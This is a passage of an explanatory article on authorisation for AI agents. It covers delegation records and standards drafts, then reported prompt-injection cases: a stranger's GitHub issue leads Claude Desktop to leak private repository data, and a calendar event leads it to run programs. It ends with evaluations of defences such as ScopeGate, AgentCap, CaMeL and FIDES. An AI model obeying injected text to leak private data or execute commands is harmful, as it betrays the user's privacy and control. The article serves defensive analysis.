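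Much of the difficulty lies in that translation. "Deal with these invoices" might mean summarising, filing or paying them. If a model chooses the permissions after reading the invoices, a stranger's text can influence the choice. If it chooses them before reading anything, it may grant too few for the task or add extra ones just in case. Having the user review the rules helps if they are short enough to read.

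Abhishek Goswami's *Agentic JWT* (2025) ties each request to the user's intent and, optionally, to a step in an approved workflow. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) The token identifies an agent by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its prompt, tools and configuration. Replacing the agent or giving it another tool changes the hash. But the hash doesn't cover an invoice that the agent reads while working, so a misleading message in the invoice would leave it unchanged. The link to a workflow is more useful here, because a service that checks the workflow can refuse a payment if the approved workflow for summaries has no payment step.

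Other designs focus more on recording the path a request takes or limiting the authority passed along it. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records a person's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent adds a signed step to a chain that can only grow. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can verify the chain offline. With Biscuit tokens, an agent can add restrictions before passing a token on but can't remove existing ones, so an assistant with read-only access couldn't give a finance agent permission to pay.

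### Where the standards stand

None of these proposals is an established standard for AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has several overlapping drafts. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a common way to represent actors, because existing specifications do so inconsistently across token types and don't classify what kind of entity an actor is. That version was due to expire on 1 November. Prasad and colleagues' draft expires on 17 December unless they renew or replace it.

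A broader draft, AIMS, treats agents as workloads (running programs with their own identities) and is meant to preserve the user's context for authorisation and auditing. In mid-August it was still an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. An IETF working group was separately drafting standards for workload identity, which can identify the running program but not the task a person gave it.

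The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In a post based on those responses, NIST described many of the problems as ones identity systems have had for decades.

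NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as seeking feedback. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the project's description uses in place of the concept paper's "AI".) The page does not specify whether the project will lead to a working demonstration or some other kind of guidance.

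Current practice is behind even the published standards. A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. This industry survey may not be representative, but better record-keeping would help many organisations before any new standard arrives.

### Testing a delegation record on the invoice case

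In the original invoice case, the person wants only a summary, and a message in the inbox prompts the payment. Suppose the payment service receives the valid credential and a complete record that names the person, the assistant and the finance agent in the right order. Whether the record stops the payment depends on what else it contains.

In a second, harder case, the person asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and one message contains a false bank account number.

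| What the record contains | The person asked for a summary | The person asked for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the user and agents | Payment goes through | Payment goes to the false account |
| Names, with a signature for each step | Payment goes through | Payment goes to the false account |
| Signed steps, with limits that can only narrow | Service refuses the payment | Payment goes to the false account, unless the limits specify the right one |

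Names alone do not help in either case, because the person did start the task and both agents did take part. The signatures make those facts harder to deny. Limits stop the payment in the summary case because the finance agent can't receive a permission that the assistant never had. This works even if both agents have accepted the stranger's instruction, as long as the payment service checks the limits.

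In the payment case, the task requires the permission that the stranger wants to exploit. A limit on the total would reduce the loss, and a list of approved accounts would prevent it, but somebody has to draw up that list from a source other than the message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* has an example in which a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. The limit would stop a $5,000 charge, but not a misleading web page that steers the agent to a $1,400 flight.

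According to the same paper, a signature can show that the holder of a key delegated authority or performed a step, but not that a person understood and intended the particular result. More cryptography would not fix this, because a model's choices come between the person's request and the final action.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale similarly argues that identity checks establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for the action. Kale proposes that software outside the model sign a summary of the user's request together with the operation it calls for, and that each tool compare the signed data with what it is about to do. In the summary case, the tool would find no match for a payment. In the payment case, the operation would match, so the signed data would also have to cover the recipient. The software would also have to translate ordinary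 sentences into operations, the same problem that South and colleagues face.

A record that names the user can mislead an investigator. After the first payment, the log shows a valid chain from the user to the payment service, which looks like proof that the user authorised the payment. If the log also contains the original task, the investigator can see that the user asked for a summary, which suggests that they did not authorise the payment. Recording the task therefore has some value even when no program can check the payment against it.

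### When a local tool drops or merges the chain

All of this assumes that every program passes the record on. Local tools often can't, because MCP has no dedicated field for the person's identity or approval. If a local server uses one stored key for a payment service, that service can identify only the key's owner, whatever record the server received.

Cloud platforms can also lose the requester's identity. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents, an agent acts under a role its operator set up. The logs can link every call to that role, but not to the person the agent was acting for.

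A program seldom loses anything by leaving out its caller. In Quire, a deputy that drops its caller regains its own full permissions. In token exchange, a program that supplies no actor token can still receive an impersonation token. A service can respond by refusing requests without a complete chain, but it would then reject older tools that can't supply one. Even then, a tool that starts a new chain in its own name may look like an honest original requester, so the service would need a separate rule about which programs may start a task.

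Merging requests causes different errors. Suppose a local mail tool puts requests from two agents in one queue. If it remembers only the latest caller, it may send one agent's message under the other's authority. Quire's design suggests a remedy, since an app can save the record it received with each request and attach that record again when it acts on the request. An MCP server would have to do this for each request, because requests for unrelated tasks may share a connection.

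When a program combines the permissions of several callers, the result depends on how it combines them. A single-copy app under IPC inspection ends up with

P_start(D) ∩ P(R₁) ∩ P(R₂) ∩ …

so it can do only what all its callers could do. This is safe but may leave the app unable to do its job. A tool that collects tokens from several callers and uses whichever one works has the union of their permissions instead. It then serves several masters, as Hardy's compiler did, and one caller may benefit from another's access.

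Sometimes it makes sense for a tool to merge requests. An assistant might ask two agents to research suppliers and then write one order based on both answers. Nested actor fields describe a single chain of callers, so they have no natural way to represent two branches that merge. Prasad and colleagues leave merging out of their draft. The assistant could record itself as the only actor, which would hide both agents, or record one branch and hide the other. Labels on the data in the order could name both sources, but the software would have to track which parts of each answer the model had used.

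## Checking each tool call and tracing the text behind it

A delegation record can list every program that handled a request but omit the text that led a model to make it. In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed how such text can influence an agent connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. In their demonstration, the user had chosen every program in the chain, and the access token was valid.

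### A public issue and a private repository

Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub code repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user had a public repository and several private ones, and had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. A stranger had written one of them, and the model treated its text as instructions. It read the private repositories and copied some of what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could see it. The leaked data included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

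The model was the confused deputy here. The server received well-formed calls with a token that covered all the repositories, so it had no basis for refusing them. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Willison (2025) calls the combination behind the leak a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one would have prevented the leak.

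Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The company sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits from such findings, but the case does not require an unusual setup.

### A calendar event and a program on the computer

In February 2026, a similar error of trust affected a local tool. Claude Desktop extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, they run without a sandbox and with full privileges on the computer. LayerX's researchers asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, and Claude passed them to an extension that could run programs. The calendar connection and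 the extension both worked as designed, but Claude gave the event's text the same authority as the user's request.

LayerX counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users, and rated the flaw's severity 10, the maximum. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to change anything, telling the researchers that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson added that the user has to install the tools on purpose and allow them to run without prompts.

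That condition reduces the number of people at risk, and LayerX's score doesn't seem to reflect it. But a user who turns off the prompts gives permission for their own tasks. Nobody gave the author of a calendar event permission to run programs, just as nobody at Tymshare gave the compiler's users permission to write over the billing file. The user's vague request made things worse, because the model could read "take care of it" as an instruction to act on whatever the events contain.

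### Exposing a tool is not authorising a call

One response to these cases is to put a fixed check, written in ordinary code, between the model and its tools, and to apply it to every call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for such a check in particular versions of the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The purpose of the June 2026 audit was to determine whether, after a model proposes a call, any code compares the actual argument values with a policy and refuses the call if the comparison fails.

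None of the three does this by default. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating" (Hardy uses "capability" differently). LangChain then finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies. Checking the form of an account number can catch a malformed one, but it can't show whether the money should go to that account.

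The finding concerns defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic does not call it a vulnerability in any of the three products. Developers can add human approval or their own checks. Stripe may have further checks in its remote server, which the audit did not cover. But when a toolkit leaves authorisation to each developer, some will omit it, as happened with MCP servers.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate called ScopeGate, which allows or denies each proposed call without consulting a model. It has five stages:

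1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value from an approved list.
3. **Money ceiling.** A payment must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, which limits repeated payments.
5. **Default deny.** The gate refuses any call that has not passed every stage, including one that causes an error.

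The operator has to write the policy without using any model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the same injected text that changes the account in a proposed call might also change the list of approved accounts.

The main test simulated a misled model with a fixed output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate blocked the identical call because its list of allowed accounts contained only the merchant's own. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

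Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared ways around the gate, including altered spellings, wrong data types and odd amounts, and none worked. These tests had already exposed an error in an earlier prototype. It rejected amounts greater than a limit, so it let through "not a number", a special value in programming languages that is never greater than any limit. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the gate's reasons for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the gate allowed the remaining two, which were harmless.

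These zeros mainly show that the code compares values correctly. The list had only one approved account, so the gate rejects every other account by design, and the tests show little about how it would work for a business that pays hundreds of suppliers. The gate wrongly refused none of the ten harmless calls, but that is a small sample. The same author created the gate, the attacks and the benchmark, and presents the results as limited to these tests.

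In a separate comparison of 27 models, injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship model never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models always did. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may therefore take on much more risk. A gate might be worth having because it applies the same limits to both kinds of model.

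ScopeGate's decision depends on the tool, the arguments, the policy and the key, not on who asked. It therefore works equally well against injected text, a sabotaged model and an honest mistake, but it also allows a payment to an approved account whether the user or a stranger prompted it.

### Permission for a single call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, add a check on where an argument came from. Their system, AgentCap, stands between an agent and its MCP servers. With each call, the agent has to declare a purpose, such as paying a bill. AgentCap then issues a signed token for that call if seven conditions hold:

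- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments have an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The session already holds any permission that must come first.
- The new permission does not complete a forbidden combination.

A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once. This removes much of the ambient authority that a long-lived token gives an agent.

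However, the token names bank transfers as the resource but doesn't name the recipient, so it is not quite a capability in Hardy's sense. AgentCap's source check covers the recipient by rejecting any protected value that appears only in untrusted content. It would reject an account number found only in a stranger's invoice, but accept it if the user had also typed it.

The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result reduces it:

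t_new = 0.7 × t_old.

Three in a row bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. After the second, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it loses all its permissions, so an attacker has few chances to find a gap in the policy using injected text.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, plus 949 runs with planted attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks.

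| Test | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change the model's written answer, which checking tool calls can't prevent. Some changed an argument that the policy did not protect, and others used a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted.

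AgentCap only slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks, but the test conditions helped. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks, and froze them before the AgentDojo runs. Real users ask for things that no policy author has read in advance. An alternative system, Progent, has a model write the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, it completed 60% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 75%. It often failed because its policies blocked legitimate values that the model had not foreseen. Each result comes from a single run, and nobody has yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

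Rules about combinations of calls seem especially useful against leaks. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) explain that network access is appropriate for a question about the weather but may be unsafe after the agent has read sensitive local files. Their full set of rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but did much worse without the rules on combinations.

### A plan that outside text cannot rewrite

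A different response is to label data by its source and follow the labels, as Rajani and colleagues did in their small programming language. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, adapts this to AI agents by using two language models, only one of which reads outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
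2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, a quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter records the sources of each value and who may read it. A policy checks these records before every tool call.

Suppose a user wants to send Bob a message, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. A stranger's post in the channel cannot add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the post. The post could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address. But the address is recorded as coming from the channel, so the policy can block any message to it.

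*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports later tests of CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on newer models. Between 0% and about 6% of attacks succeeded against the two defences, even when software generated new attacks. The share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 26% to 67%, so the choice of defence and model affects task completion more than it affects protection against attacks.

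CaMeL checks each call when the plan reaches it, which may be after many earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues' successor, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan first. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules such as

AG(send money ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

"AG" means "at every point on every possible path", and "tainted" means the value may depend on untrusted data. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker reports the path that failed, and the planner can try to repair it before any tool runs. The check only approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, since some facts only become known during the task.

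### Labels on everything the agent reads

An agent that must plan everything in advance struggles with tasks whose next step depends on what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed a system at Microsoft that plans as it goes. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data two labels. One states whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Data that combines x and y is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are

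S(xy) = S(x) ∩ S(y).

Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two policies. A call with consequences may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data with permitted readers S to an audience R may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S.

With labels alone, reading one email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent could do little afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results and gives the planner only a name for each one. The planner can have a quarantined model summarise a stored email, then send the summary without reading it. Policies can allow this by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message.

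If the planner has to decide something based on the email, such as whether to create a meeting, it can request a yes-or-no answer. The sender can still influence that answer, but one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model now far behind the best. A basic agent fell for 152 attacks, while FIDES fell for 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. Two of the researchers' choices helped produce the last result. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were unlikely to miss an attack. They also did not count attacks that only changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data, such as an email that got the agent to send an empty summary.

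The percentages of ordinary tasks completed show what the policies cost:

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the lost work everywhere except in travel, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the stored values. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel result for FIDES from 41% to 68%.

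### What later systems gain and lose

Papers from the second half of 2026 report few or no successful attacks on their systems, so it is more useful to compare how much work the systems allow. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first. With label checks off, only four of 949 attacks on it succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. That loss is too large for most purposes, though a bank might accept it.

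*APPA* (2026) tested a system that helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after a refusal. Under attack, the agent completed 69% to 77% of tasks without the attack succeeding, compared with 36% to 45% for one version of FIDES. The comparison covers only the policies tested, and other FIDES policies might do better.

Another approach is to remove labels that data doesn't need. Labels tend to spread to everything a model writes, including text unrelated to the untrusted source, a problem known as label creep. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method for estimating which inputs affected an output. In tests with an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, the method removed half of the label creep, and a FIDES-style policy still stopped all 34 attack calls. The estimate missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. The attack result is encouraging, but an attacker who learned to cause such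 misses could weaken the policy.

### The GitHub case with each safeguard

ScopeGate's rules prevent the leak if the list of approved repositories contains only the public one, because the agent then cannot read the private ones. But if the user works in both the public and private repositories, all of them are on the list and every call in the attack passes. No list can cover the text of a pull request, because that text is different every time.

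Invariant Labs proposed a rule that takes earlier calls into account and limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would stop an agent that had read the public issues from opening a private repository, but it would also stop the agent from copying a bug fix from one project to another.

GitHub added narrower protections. In August 2025, it introduced a check that blocks calls containing detected secrets, such as credentials, from reaching public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check would not have caught the salary or the moving plans, which don't look like credentials. In December, it announced a lockdown mode (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's documentation, this mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code when it reads public repositories. This would have hidden the stranger's issue, but it would also hide legitimate bug reports from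 strangers, which may be what the user asked the agent to read.

Lockdown mode itself had a confused deputy problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw in servers that several people shared over a network. The server set up its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials and kept using those credentials for every later user.

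Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies labels to this case. The issue is labelled public and untrusted, and the private files are labelled private and trusted. The agent can read both, but its context then becomes untrusted and private, and the policy does not let it post anything in public. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can continue without interruption.

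| Safeguard | Effect on the leak | Ordinary work it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved repositories | Prevents it if the private ones are not on the list | Work in any repository not on the list |
| One repository per session | Prevents the agent from reading the private data | Tasks that need two repositories |
| Secret detection | Stops credentials, but not other private facts | Little |
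| Lockdown mode | Hides the stranger's issue | Reading reports from outsiders |
| Labels | Prevent the agent from publishing what it read | Public replies after reading both an outsider's text and private files |

The labels are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is reasonable if only colleagues write there, but it would be wrong if somebody had pasted a customer's email into an issue.

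GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes finer labels for GitHub's automated workflows, which rank content by its author's relationship to the project. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, and comments from unknown accounts rank near the bottom. A maintainer can endorse a single issue with a thumbs-up, which raises its rank. An agent sees only items above a chosen level. The system also tracks private data but does not yet restrict where that data goes, so it can't prevent a leak between repositories if an instruction gets past the filter.

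### What each safeguard records about the requester

In the GitHub case, every call arrived with the user's token, so an ordinary log would list the user as the requester. A gate like ScopeGate can also record which calls it refused and at which stage. That record would help an investigator who found a refused call to a private repository, but it would not show where the request came from.

AgentCap keeps a fuller record of the agent, the permission, the reason for the decision and the declared purpose. But the model supplies the purpose. If injected text has misled the model into making a payment, it may declare that it is paying a bill, and the log will then contain a false account of what the user wanted.

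An "untrusted" label on the pull request would cast doubt on the log's simple account by showing that somebody other than the user could have influenced the request, but it would not show which issue was responsible. FIDES can use more detailed labels that list everyone who might have written part of a text, and such a label could include the stranger. But the user's own message counts as trusted by default, so a delegation record would still have to supply the user's name.

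Investigators may also be able to trace a tool call to its source after the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the record of a completed run and links each sensitive action to the content that led to it. It looks for copied text, influence on the agent's choices, and data the agent stored and used later. This suits an inquiry better than prevention, since the pull request would already be public by then. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats tracing and enforcement as parts of the same problem, because a policy can use a value's history only if some program recorded it.

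### Choices an outsider can still make

A fixed check cannot detect who chose among the values it permits. If ScopeGate's list has two approved suppliers, a misleading invoice could get the agent to pay the wrong one. AgentCap would have the same problem if the user had mentioned both suppliers' accounts, because both would then appear in trusted text.

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to a plan, but a plan can contain alternative branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen. Their plans need many branches because the planner can't know in advance what the screen will show. Misleading content on the screen can steer the agent into the wrong branch, even though the plan allows every step in that branch. The paper calls this branch steering, a form of the implicit influence that Rajani and colleagues described.

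Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent all influence of this kind. They argue that full protection would essentially mean forbidding any public action after the agent has read private data, even if the data didn't affect the action. Their choice seems sensible for a general assistant. However, a stranger's issue could still lead the agent to mark a serious bug as unimportant, if the policy counts that as a minor action. This could happen without private data leaving or the agent acting outside one repository.

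### Labels that stop at a local tool

Labels protect a task only if each program passes them on. Microsoft sends them in MCP's existing general metadata field, which clients unaware of the labels can ignore. GitHub's server attaches labels to its results, but a separate service has to enforce them, according to the package's documentation on pkg.go.dev. When Microsoft described the work in June 2026, the experimental version in GitHub's command-line assistant enforced policies for selected tools from GitHub's server and did not support other MCP servers.

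Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. In LayerX's case, a correctly labelled calendar would mark an outsider's event as untrusted, and a policy could then keep it from causing a program to run. If the calendar were unlabelled, the framework would trust the event as much as the user's own words. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but an agent with many old tools would run into refusals or approval prompts much sooner.

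A label can also disappear on the user's own disk when one local tool saves a private document as an ordinary file and another opens it later. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that tracks sensitive data inside the operating system. When a program reads a sensitive file, Argus marks the program, any file it then writes, and any other program it starts. Argus can therefore connect a password file to an archive that a different program later uploads, without help from either program's developer.

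Argus also tracks the channel that carries tool results to the agent, so after one sensitive result, the agent and every command it starts remain marked for the rest of the session. Argus sends these commands for closer review, even those normally on the approved list, but does not block them all. The marks follow secrets, not instructions, so they would help more with a leak like GitHub's than with LayerX's calendar event.

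### When the user wants the document obeyed

Some of the refusals are hard to avoid. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES refuses because the payment would depend on an untrusted file. As with the phone number in the scanned letter, the label doesn't show that the user wanted the file to be used this way.

Microsoft's framework can turn a refusal into a request for approval that names the tool and the label that caused the problem, which gives the user more information than an ordinary prompt. In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop would by default have prompted the user to approve one tool call at a time. A prompt based on labels could warn the user that the agent had read a stranger's issue and was about to make private data public.

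The warning would also appear less often, because calls that satisfy the policy need no approval. But in Microsoft's framework, once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless a developer removes the text. In a long session, a user could see the same warning for one harmless action after another.
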